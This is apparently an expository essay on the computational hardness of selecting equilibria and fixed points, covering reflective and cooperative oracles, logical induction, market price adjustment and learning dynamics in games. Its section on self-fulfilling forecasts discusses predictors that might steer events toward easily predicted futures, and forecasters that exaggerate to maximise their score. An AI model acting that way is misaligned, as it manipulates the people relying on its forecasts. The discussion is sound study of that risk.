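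The stag hunt, which Goldberg uses as an example, shows what can go wrong when agents compute different fixed points. Two hunters, Ann and Ben, each choose between a stag and a hare. They get 8 each if both hunt the stag. Anyone who hunts a hare gets 1, and anyone who hunts the stag alone gets 0. The game has three equilibria: both hunt the stag, both hunt hares, or each hunts the stag with probability 1/8. If Ann computes the stag equilibrium and Ben computes the hare equilibrium, Ann gets 0 and Ben gets 1. Each has found a true fixed point and played a best reply to it, but has wrongly predicted what the other would hunt.

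Choosing different equilibria can't hurt either player in a two-player zero-sum game, because each player's part of any equilibrium guarantees the same average payoff whatever the opponent does. In other games, the agents need to agree on a method as well as on the game. Two copies of one deterministic algorithm will find the same fixed point if they receive the same input. The logical induction algorithm, for example, takes the first acceptable list of prices, so the result depends on the order in which it tries the lists. Scarf's method could find different prices that also satisfy the logical induction criterion, so two inductors that used different methods might disagree about sentences like the one above.

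### Asking for a good equilibrium

Agents might instead agree on a principle, such as "play the equilibrium with the highest payoffs", but this makes the search harder. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a two-player game has more than one equilibrium. They proved the same for deciding whether a game has an equilibrium that gives every player at least a certain payoff. Megiddo's argument against NP-hardness doesn't apply to these problems, because the equilibrium being sought need not exist. It doesn't apply to finding the best equilibrium either, because although one always exists, nobody knows a quick way to check that a given equilibrium is the best.

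Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, obtain these results and several others from one construction. It turns a logical formula with n variables into a symmetric two-player game. Each player chooses a literal (a variable or its negation), a variable, a clause, or a fallback action called f. The payoffs are as follows:

- Two literals earn 1 each, or −2 each if one is the negation of the other.
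- A clause earns 2 against a literal that is not in it, and 2 − n against one that is.
- A variable earns 2 against a literal of any other variable, and 2 − n against either of its own.
- Literals, clauses and variables all earn −2 against anything that is not a literal.
- The fallback f earns 0 against itself and 1 against everything else.

If both players choose f, neither can gain by switching, so every such game has an equilibrium with payoffs of 0. Suppose some assignment makes the formula true, and both players choose each of its n true literals with probability 1/n. Each then earns 1. A player who switches to a clause containing k of these literals earns 2 − k on average, which is no improvement if k is at least 1. If the assignment had left a clause false, k would be 0 for that clause and switching to it would earn 2. The option of switching to a variable similarly makes it unprofitable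 for the players to neglect any variable of the formula.

Conitzer and Sandholm prove that there are no other equilibria. A second equilibrium therefore exists exactly when the formula can be made true. The number of equilibria is one more than the number of satisfying assignments, so counting equilibria is at least as hard as counting those assignments. It is also NP-hard to tell whether any equilibrium is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off.

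Finding an equilibrium of these games is easy, since both players can choose f. Writing down an oracle that makes two agents play f is just as easy. But an oracle under which they earn 1 each would reveal a satisfying assignment, so the only hard part is finding a better fixed point than the obvious one.

### Approximately good equilibria

Allowing errors helps less when the equilibrium must be a good one than when any equilibrium will do. *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium* (Austrin, Braverman and Chlamtáč, 2011) compares the search for a good approximate equilibrium with the hidden clique problem. That problem starts with n points, each pair linked with probability 1/2. Someone then secretly picks a small group of points and links all of its members to one another. The task is to find the group. With a million points, trying all groups of a few dozen would reveal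 a hidden group of that size, but this takes quasi-polynomial time. In 2011 the best polynomial-time algorithm needed a group of about √n points, or roughly a thousand.

Austrin and colleagues define an equilibrium's value as the average of the two players' payoffs, which lie between 0 and 1. They prove that for every fixed error below 1/2, finding an approximate equilibrium whose value is close to that of the best exact one is as hard as finding a hidden clique of size proportional to log n. At an error of exactly 1/2, a simple polynomial-time algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium with at least the value of the best exact one. By 2011, a polynomial-time algorithm could find *some* approximate equilibrium at an error of about 0.34, so for errors between that and 1/2, the difficulty appears to come only from requiring a near-best value.

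If the permitted error is small enough, finding an approximate equilibrium worth at least 0.01 is as hard as finding a hidden clique, even in a game with an equilibrium worth 0.99. Deciding whether a game has two clearly different approximate equilibria is also as hard as finding a hidden clique. Still, sampling short lists of actions finds good approximate equilibria in quasi-polynomial time, so approximation makes the choice much easier than NP-complete problems are thought to be.

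### Following one particular path

Another way to choose a fixed point is to specify a procedure and accept whatever it finds. In End-of-Line, the natural procedure is to follow the path from the zero string to its end. The PPAD version of the problem requires only an end of some path. According to Goldberg, Papadimitriou observed that finding the end of the path that starts at the zero string is PSPACE-complete.

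The proof turns a long computation into a path. Each vertex describes the complete state of a computer with limited memory, S computes the next state, and P computes the previous one. Ordinary computations can't run backwards, but a computer can make them reversible by storing a few well-chosen earlier states, like the pebbles in the cryptographic constructions. The end of the path from the zero string then contains the result of the computation. The ends of other paths give no information about the result. A computer can quickly check that a vertex is an end, but it has no obvious quick way to check that the vertex is the end of the path from the zero string.

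Game theorists have proposed procedures of this kind for choosing equilibria. A homotopy method starts with a game G₀ that has an obvious equilibrium and gradually changes its payoffs into those of the game G:

Gₜ = (1 − t)G₀ + tG.

As t goes from 0 to 1, the method follows the equilibrium, which should move continuously. Sometimes t has to decrease before it can increase again. The Lemke–Howson algorithm works this way too. It starts by adding a bonus to one player's payoff for a certain action, large enough that the player is sure to take it, and then follows the equilibrium until the bonus is gone.

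Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010), in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, prove that finding any of the equilibria the Lemke–Howson algorithm could reach is PSPACE-complete. Finding the equilibrium chosen by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's selection process, which was meant to identify the most plausible one, is also PSPACE-complete. So no algorithm can find a Lemke–Howson solution in polynomial time unless every PSPACE problem can be solved in polynomial time.

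The proof reuses the coloured strips that represent paths in a Brouwer function. It starts from a function without the strips and gradually adds them, so the moving fixed point has to travel along the strip it starts on. The planar construction reconnects strips that cross. Here that could lead the fixed point to the wrong end, so the proof uses three dimensions, where strips can pass one another.

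### Cooperative oracles

Several forum posts propose building the choice into the oracle. *Cooperative Oracles: Introduction* (2017) considers two players in the prisoner's dilemma who each cooperate with the same probability as the other. Every shared probability p is a fixed point. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for cooperation, 1 each for defection, 5 and 0 if only one defects), each player earns 1 + 3p − p² on average, which rises from 1 at p = 0 to 3 at p = 1. A cooperative oracle should therefore pick p = 1. If the agents simply choose best replies, the oracle has no choice to make, because mutual defection is the only fixed point.

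Requiring an oracle to be Pareto-optimal for all programs at once rules nothing out. For every program with some goal there is another with the opposite goal, so any change of oracle makes some program worse off, and every oracle counts as optimal. A jailer who wants both prisoners to defect would be enough to block cooperation. *Cooperative Oracles: Stratified Pareto Optima and Almost Stratified Pareto Optima* proposes choosing in stages. It first takes a group of players who depend only on one another, chooses a Pareto-optimal fixed point for them, and keeps that choice when it moves on to players who depend on the group. The jailer's preferences don't affect which fixed point is chosen for the prisoners, because the prisoners' programs never refer to the jailer.

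With infinitely many players, this procedure may have no first step. The post describes an endless chain in which each player wants to output 1 as often as possible. A player outputs 1 half as often as the previous player does, or with any probability if the previous player never outputs 1. Going backwards, the probabilities would double until they exceeded 1, so everyone before some point must always output 0. But any of those players could switch to 1 without hurting the players it depends on. So no choice is optimal, and the post instead uses limits of optimal choices, which exist. In this example, every player always outputs 0 in the limit.

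A comment on the post describes a simpler difficulty. Suppose the jailer must give a bonus of 10⁻¹⁰ to one prisoner. Now everyone depends on everyone else, the jailer's wishes count in full, and any shared probability of cooperation is optimal again. The post's author agreed and had no solution.

Pareto optimality can also leave more than one fixed point to choose from. In an example from *Cooperative Oracles: Nonexploited Bargaining*, the first player always cooperates. If the second player's only condition is that it not cooperate more often than the first, it may cooperate with any probability. When it cooperates more, the first player gains and it loses, so all these outcomes are Pareto-optimal.

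*Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure that the players could carry out themselves. The space of strategies is divided into small cells, and the players take turns ruling out the cells they like least until one is left. If each cell is judged by its centre, no other cell is better than this one for one player and at least as good for the rest. A commenter noticed that the centres can be misleading. The procedure might end at a cell worth (2, 2, 3) to three players, although a nearby point in another cell is worth (100, 100, 3), because that other cell's centre is worth only 2.9999999 to the third player. The author accepted this and proposed a weaker goal, ruling out only outcomes that *all* players could improve on by some minimum amount. The number of cells is also a problem, since ten players with two actions each and cells one percentage point wide give 10²⁰ cells.

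In the formula games, computing a cooperative oracle's answers for two best-replying agents is NP-hard, whereas an ordinary reflective oracle for these agents is trivial to compute. If the formula is satisfiable, the equilibria in which both players earn 1 are Pareto improvements on the one in which both choose f, so a cooperative oracle would have to find a satisfying assignment.

### Averages of oracles

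The average of two reflective oracles is generally not a reflective oracle. For M = O(M, 1/2), the answer probabilities 0 and 1/2 are both consistent, but their average, 1/4, is not. This makes it harder to prove that agents can all choose their programs well when they anticipate which oracle will result. The natural proof applies Kakutani's theorem to a map from programs to oracles, but the theorem requires convex sets. *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* reports that in general no suitable map exists.

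A variant of M shows why. It outputs 0 with probability s and otherwise returns the oracle's answer about itself. If s is above 1/2, the only consistent answer is 0. We then lower s gradually to zero, after which the machine instead outputs 1 with a gradually rising probability t. Once t is above 1/2, the only consistent answer is 1. Between these two ranges, 0 and 1 are both consistent, and so is answering 1 with an intermediate probability, which *falls* from 1 to 0 as the machine changes. Any rule for choosing the answer must therefore jump somewhere.

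The proofs about cooperative oracles assume that each player's acceptable strategies form a convex set, but this can fail when the strategies come from an oracle. Suppose a program asks twice whether a fair coin lands heads with probability above 1/2. It plays move 1 if both answers are yes, move 2 if only the first is, and move 3 otherwise. Because the probability is exactly 1/2, the oracle may say yes with any probability q. With q = 1, the program always plays move 1. With q = 1/2, it plays the three moves with probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%. An equal mixture of these two strategies plays move 1 with a probability of 62.5% and move 3 with a probability of 25%. The probability for move 3 requires q = 0.75, but then move 1 has a probability of about 56%, so no q produces this mixture. Correlated oracles avoid this problem because mixtures of them are also correlated oracles.

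### Self-fulfilling forecasts

If several forecasts would come true once announced, whoever picks one also influences what happens. The forum post *Predictors as agents* raised this as a worry about AI systems trained only to predict. In its example, Alice and Bob work in a lab and distrust each other, and Bob consults the lab's predictor. If it predicts that Alice will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace and she supports him. The post argued that a predictor trained for accuracy would choose the future that is easiest to predict, and so steer events even though no one gave it a goal.

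In the discussion, a commenter replied that reflective oracles don't minimize any measure of error. For M = O(M, 1/2), an oracle that answers 1 half the time predicts worse than one that always answers 0 or always answers 1, but all three are equally valid. The commenter also gave an example of a simple search that ends at the less predictable fixed point. A universe queries the oracle on whether its own outcome is 1 with probability above 0.3. If the answer is yes, the outcome is 1 with probability 0.9, and if not, it is 0. Always answering yes and always answering no are both fixed points, but only the second makes the outcome certain. The search starts with an oracle that answers yes half the time, simulates a million universes, and moves the oracle 1% of the way towards the correct answer. About 45% of the outcomes are 1, which is above 0.3, so the oracle moves towards yes. Repeating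 this leads to an oracle that always answers yes, which is the fixed point with the larger prediction error.

The post's author later withdrew its argument. Suppose a model gives future A a probability of 70% and future B 30%, and its forecasts lead to these futures in the same proportions. Training then rewards the model for matching the 70–30 split, even if B is easier to predict in detail. The author still expects simpler futures to get more weight, because of how models learn. Other training methods could also bring back the original worry. For example, a method that tries many models and keeps the one with the best score would favour predictable futures, as another comment notes.

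Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), analyse forecasters who do try to maximize their score. In their example, a newspaper publishes the probability p of a run on a bank, and its readers' reactions make the true probability

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The forecasts 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-fulfilling. A standard quadratic score gives an accurate forecast p² + (1 − p)² on average, which is 0.82 for 10% and 90% and 0.52 for 60%. But the forecaster can do better by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the true probability 94.6% and the average score 0.892. The forecaster therefore has an incentive to exaggerate as well as to choose among the futures. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly self-fulfilling.

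For yes-or-no questions, other scoring rules can bring the best forecast as close to a fixed point as desired if there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect events. These rules still favour either the highest or the lowest fixed point, which for the bank means 90% or 10%. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily accurate forecasts.

The preference disappears if training treats outcomes as given and only adjusts the forecast to match them. For the bank, repeatedly replacing p with f(p) leads to 10% from a first forecast of 59%, and to 90% from a first forecast of 61%. The arbitrary starting point therefore determines the final forecast, which still affects what happens to the bank. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that such a system could be safer, because it doesn't choose the outcome to serve a goal.

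## Does the hardness count against these theories of agency?

Reflective oracles and logical inductors describe what perfect reasoners would believe about one another. One can object that real agents won't have such beliefs if no feasible process can find them. Economists and computer scientists have long argued this way about equilibrium. In a 2005 abstract reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Must-read*, Robert Axtell concludes that the complexity of computing market-clearing prices makes them "an implausible conception". Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, report the usual defence that "the players will eventually get there" however hard the computation is. That defence depends on whether players can learn an equilibrium, and the general results on learning are mostly negative too.

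### Prices that never settle

In 1874 Léon Walras proposed that markets find their equilibrium by trial and error, a process he called tâtonnement. The price of a good rises while buyers want more of it than there is, and falls while they want less. According to *Tractable General Equilibrium* (Goktas, Chura and colleagues, 2025), Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz proved in 1958 that this process converges in some kinds of economy, such as those where raising the price of one good never reduces demand for another. Herbert Scarf then found an economy with only three goods in which it never converges.

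In a standard version of Scarf's economy, three people each own one unit of a different good. The first owns good 1 and wants goods 1 and 2 in equal amounts, the second owns good 2 and wants goods 2 and 3, and the third owns good 3 and wants goods 3 and 1. Supply and demand balance only if all three prices are equal. Suppose the prices are $2, $1 and $1. The first person can then afford 2/3 of a unit of each good they want, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. Total demand for good 1 is one unit, so its price stays at $2 even though that is too high. Demand is 7/6 for good 2 and 5/6 for good 3, so the second price rises and the third falls.

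If each price changes continuously at a rate equal to the excess demand for its good, then p₁² + p₂² + p₃² and p₁p₂p₃ both stay constant. For a given sum of squares, the product is largest when the prices are equal. Prices that start unequal therefore never all become equal, and they circle the equilibrium forever. If they change in discrete steps, they spiral away from it.

A method developed by Stephen Smale does converge in Scarf's economy, but it adjusts each price using information about how demand for every good responds to every price. Simon and Saari (1978), in *Effective Price Mechanisms*, proved that no convergent mechanism can use substantially less information. Saari (1985), in *Iterative Price Mechanisms*, showed that any step-by-step mechanism that uses only a finite amount of information about excess demand fails to converge in some economies, even with two goods.

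According to Goktas and colleagues, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed in 2010 that no natural process based on excess demand can reach equilibrium in polynomial time in every competitive economy. Such a process uses only the excess demand at the prices it tries, so it resembles an algorithm that can evaluate a function but can't inspect how the function is computed.

### Players who don't know each other's payoffs

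A learning rule for games is uncoupled if each player's next move depends only on their own payoffs and on what everyone has played. *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2018) explains that this condition excludes trivial solutions, such as players agreeing on an equilibrium in advance. In 2003 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that for some families of games, each with a single Nash equilibrium, no smooth, deterministic uncoupled rule always converges.

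*Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) restates their argument for a family of three-player games. At the equilibrium, every player is indifferent between two actions. If the other two players play their equilibrium strategies, player i is indifferent and can't tell which probability xᵢ is the equilibrium one, because that depends on the other players' payoffs. A rule that makes no change at any equilibrium must therefore leave xᵢ unchanged, whatever its value.

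Let Fᵢ be the speed at which the rule changes xᵢ. Then ∂Fᵢ/∂xᵢ = 0 at the equilibrium for all three players. The proof requires the equilibrium to be stable, meaning that every eigenvalue of the matrix of derivatives ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ has a negative real part, so that small displacements die out. But the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which is zero, so they can't all have negative real parts.

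Randomized rules escape this argument. Some reach approximate equilibria by exhaustive search, which according to *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) takes unreasonably long in large games. Faster uncoupled rules may not exist, because each round of play reveals limited information. With n players and two actions each, a round reveals at most n bits, so if the players must exchange B bits to find an equilibrium, they need at least B/n rounds. *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) reports that Hart and Yishay Mansour used this kind of argument to prove that reaching exact equilibria can take a number of rounds exponential in n. Babichenko and Rubinstein's theorem about communication extends this result to approximate equilibria with some constant error.

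These bounds are on the number of rounds, not the amount of computation, so a reflective oracle would not remove them. The oracle can compute what follows from a player's beliefs, but it can't reveal an opponent's payoffs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* cites a bound on how much a Bayesian predictor has to learn. The predictor's total loss is at most proportional to log(1/w), where w is the weight it initially gives the true environment. If an environment with an L-bit description has a weight of about 2⁻ᴸ, the bound is proportional to L. With 30 players and two actions each, a single player's payoff table has about a billion entries, and most such tables have no description much shorter than the table itself. The bound therefore guarantees fast learning only when the other players have short descriptions.

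### When every payoff is known

*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves a negative result that also covers rules that use everyone's payoffs. It considers continuous, deterministic rules that depend only on the players' current strategies and leave every equilibrium unchanged. A rule counts as convergent only if it has a continuous measure of progress V that falls along every path outside the equilibria and is constant on each connected set of equilibria.

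Their counterexample is a two-player game with three actions each, whose equilibria form a closed loop in the four-dimensional space of strategies. If every starting point moved towards this loop, the rule would continuously shrink the whole space into a thin ring around it. This is impossible because the ring has a hole, and continuously shrinking a space without a hole can't create one. So some starting points must fail to converge in the required sense.

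The theorem also holds for approximate equilibria if the rule must stand still at all of them. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, gives about 0.09 as the largest error its method can handle. The approximate version applies to a range of similar games, whereas a loop of exact equilibria requires a numerical coincidence in the payoffs.

In almost all games, the rule "choose an equilibrium and move straight towards it" converges to exact equilibria, but following it requires already knowing where the equilibrium is. Biggar and colleagues prove that if a computer could quickly find the direction of movement at any point, it could solve every problem in PPAD quickly. It would only have to compute the direction at one point and search the resulting line. The actions that players use with positive probability can change only at the ends of the line, so there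 are at most three combinations to test. For each one, linear equations and inequalities determine whether the line contains an equilibrium with that combination.

Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no rule with quickly computable steps always converges to an equilibrium unless P = PPAD. The hardness of finding equilibria doesn't imply this, because a rule might take exponentially many easy steps. Similarly, each step along the path from the zero string in End-of-Line is easy, but finding the end of that path is PSPACE-complete. Biggar and colleagues prove the weaker result that if the measure of progress V is also quick to compute, then PPAD is contained in PLS, the class of local search problems. Researchers consider this containment unlikely.

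They also show why the full conjecture may be hard to prove. The usual method would query the rule at polynomially many points and use the answers to find an equilibrium. But unless P = PPAD, some convergent rule would answer every one of these queries with a tiny step in the direction given by Nash's own function, which can be computed without querying the rule. The conjecture therefore remains open, as does the claim that hardness alone prevents players from learning to play an equilibrium.

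### What an ideal can explain

Theories of reflective agents can be useful even if real agents never reach the fixed point. Fallenstein and colleagues describe the perfect Bayesian reasoner as a mathematically manageable first approximation. They suggest that studying perfect reasoners who are part of their world could clarify which features of real systems come from limited computation and which come from being part of their environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019) has a similar aim. It describes AIXI as an agent whose workings feel understood, and seeks an equally good understanding of agents that are part of their environment.

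In matching pennies, unlimited computing power doesn't help two deterministic players predict each other, so the difficulty comes from their being part of the world they predict. This explanation holds even though equilibria in larger games are hard to compute.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google use the same approach to study cooperation. Their agents predict their own actions as well as their observations. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence of the copy's choice, and therefore cooperate. Standard game theory recommends defecting because it treats the two choices as independent. The two theories would still disagree even if both agents could compute everything instantly.

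Meulemans and colleagues suggest that their idealized agents could set a "gold standard" for learning among agents that are part of their environment. They also consider the idealized agents a useful model of current AI agents built on systems that predict both actions and observations. The idealized agents' predictor, which the paper calls a reflective universal inductor, provably exists, so the standard is consistent. But the existence proof doesn't show how closely a real system could approach that standard.

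An ideal is also a good approximation only if small departures from it have small effects. Physicists can often ignore friction for this reason, but small departures from a fixed point sometimes have large effects. In the 100-round prisoner's dilemma, tolerating a tiny loss is enough to turn constant defection into constant cooperation, and in endless games small forecasting errors can destroy the grain of truth. The ideal is therefore a better guide to how much agents can gain by deviating than to what they will do.

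Some problems also exist only because computation is limited. For example, an agent may have to decide whether to trust a successor whose reasoning it can't check. A theory of unlimited reasoners is little help with this problem, since such reasoners could check everything.

### Do the hard cases come up?

PPAD-hardness describes the worst case, and ordinary cases may be much easier. Goktas and colleagues tested this for markets using a modified form of tâtonnement, which takes a trial step, observes the excess demand at the trial prices, and uses that to adjust the original prices. This process provably converges in Scarf's economy. In simulated economies with up to 1,000 consumers and 1,000 goods, it converged quickly in most cases, but more slowly when consumers treated goods as perfect substitutes. The economies it solved quickly included a type for which finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete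 in general. The researchers' proof of fast convergence assumes that demand doesn't change too abruptly along the path the prices take, which is hard to check in advance.

*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) gives a comparable result for games with equilibria in which nobody randomizes. No simple learning rule of the kind it studies reaches such an equilibrium in every game that has one. But when there are many more players than actions per player, one simple rule reaches one with probability 1 in all but an exponentially small fraction of these games. The result does not bound how long this takes, and it excludes games like matching pennies, where every equilibrium requires randomization.

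Milionis and colleagues, however, cite simulations in which many learning rules behave chaotically across wide classes of games and never settle down. Randomly generated games may also be a poor guide to the games agents actually play. A player in matching pennies, unlike a seller of wheat, benefits from being hard to predict and so might have a reason to create hard instances deliberately.

This reply only partly helps the two theories of reflective agents, because their guarantees cover every case, including programs and traders that use cryptography to generate hard instances. A theory limited to typical opponents could avoid these instances, but it would have to specify which opponents are typical.

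### How much of the cost comes from the fixed point?

Another defence is that the fixed point makes an agent that already considers every possible program only slightly harder to compute. This is correct in terms of computability. Solomonoff's predictor is limit-computable but not computable, like the reflective oracle of Leike and colleagues, and AIXI isn't even limit-computable, although neither the predictor nor AIXI models agents like itself. Anyone who accepts these two as useful ideals has little reason to reject reflective oracles for being uncomputable.

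In a small, known game, by contrast, almost all the difficulty is in finding a forecast that remains correct once both players act on it. Suppose two players have 1,000 actions each and can look up all the payoffs in a table. Given a forecast of the opponent's strategy, a player can find the best reply with about a million multiplications, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The defence therefore works for universal agents but not for the agents somebody might actually build, which operate in limited, well-understood settings.

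The running time of the logical induction algorithm doesn't count against the logical induction criterion, because Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm only to show that the criterion can be satisfied. But the criterion itself prevents any logical inductor from computing its prices in polynomial time.

### Should a theory of agency come with a feasible algorithm?

On a stricter view, a theory of agency should describe agents that could exist. Biggar and colleagues apply this standard to learning. They call the known rules that converge to Nash equilibria "unsuitable as models of player behavior", because nobody knows how to compute each step of these rules quickly. They would rather replace Nash equilibrium with a concept that takes computation into account.

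Biggar and colleagues' proposal uses the replicator dynamic, in which the probability of an action grows if the action does better than the player's average and shrinks if it does worse. The "meaning" of a game would be where this process leads from each possible distribution of starting points. In matching pennies, it usually circles the 50–50 strategies forever instead of settling at a single point. The proposal's feasibility is still open, because they only conjecture that polynomial-time algorithms can describe all the patterns in which the process may end up and determine which one a given starting point leads to. The proposal also doesn't address the original question, because players who follow the replicator dynamic react to current payoffs without predicting one another.

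Infra-Bayesian agents still make predictions, but under weaker assumptions. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy says that the theory was developed to analyse learning algorithms when one can't assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Reflective oracles make that assumption true by expanding the set of hypotheses to include worlds that contain similar agents, which requires a fixed point. An infra-Bayesian agent can do without this expansion, but its guarantees are weaker.

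If feasible means polynomial time in every case, the demand would also rule out ordinary Bayesian reasoning. Suppose an agent considers all assignments to the variables of a logical formula equally likely. Deciding whether the formula has a probability above zero is then NP-complete, even with no other agent involved. The strict demand therefore counts against perfect rationality in general, not just its reflective form.

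A more modest requirement would be for a theory to specify which predictions its agents can compute and what they are guaranteed to achieve with them. The auction agents of Oesterheld and colleagues nearly meet this requirement, although they are not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium when they play against one another.
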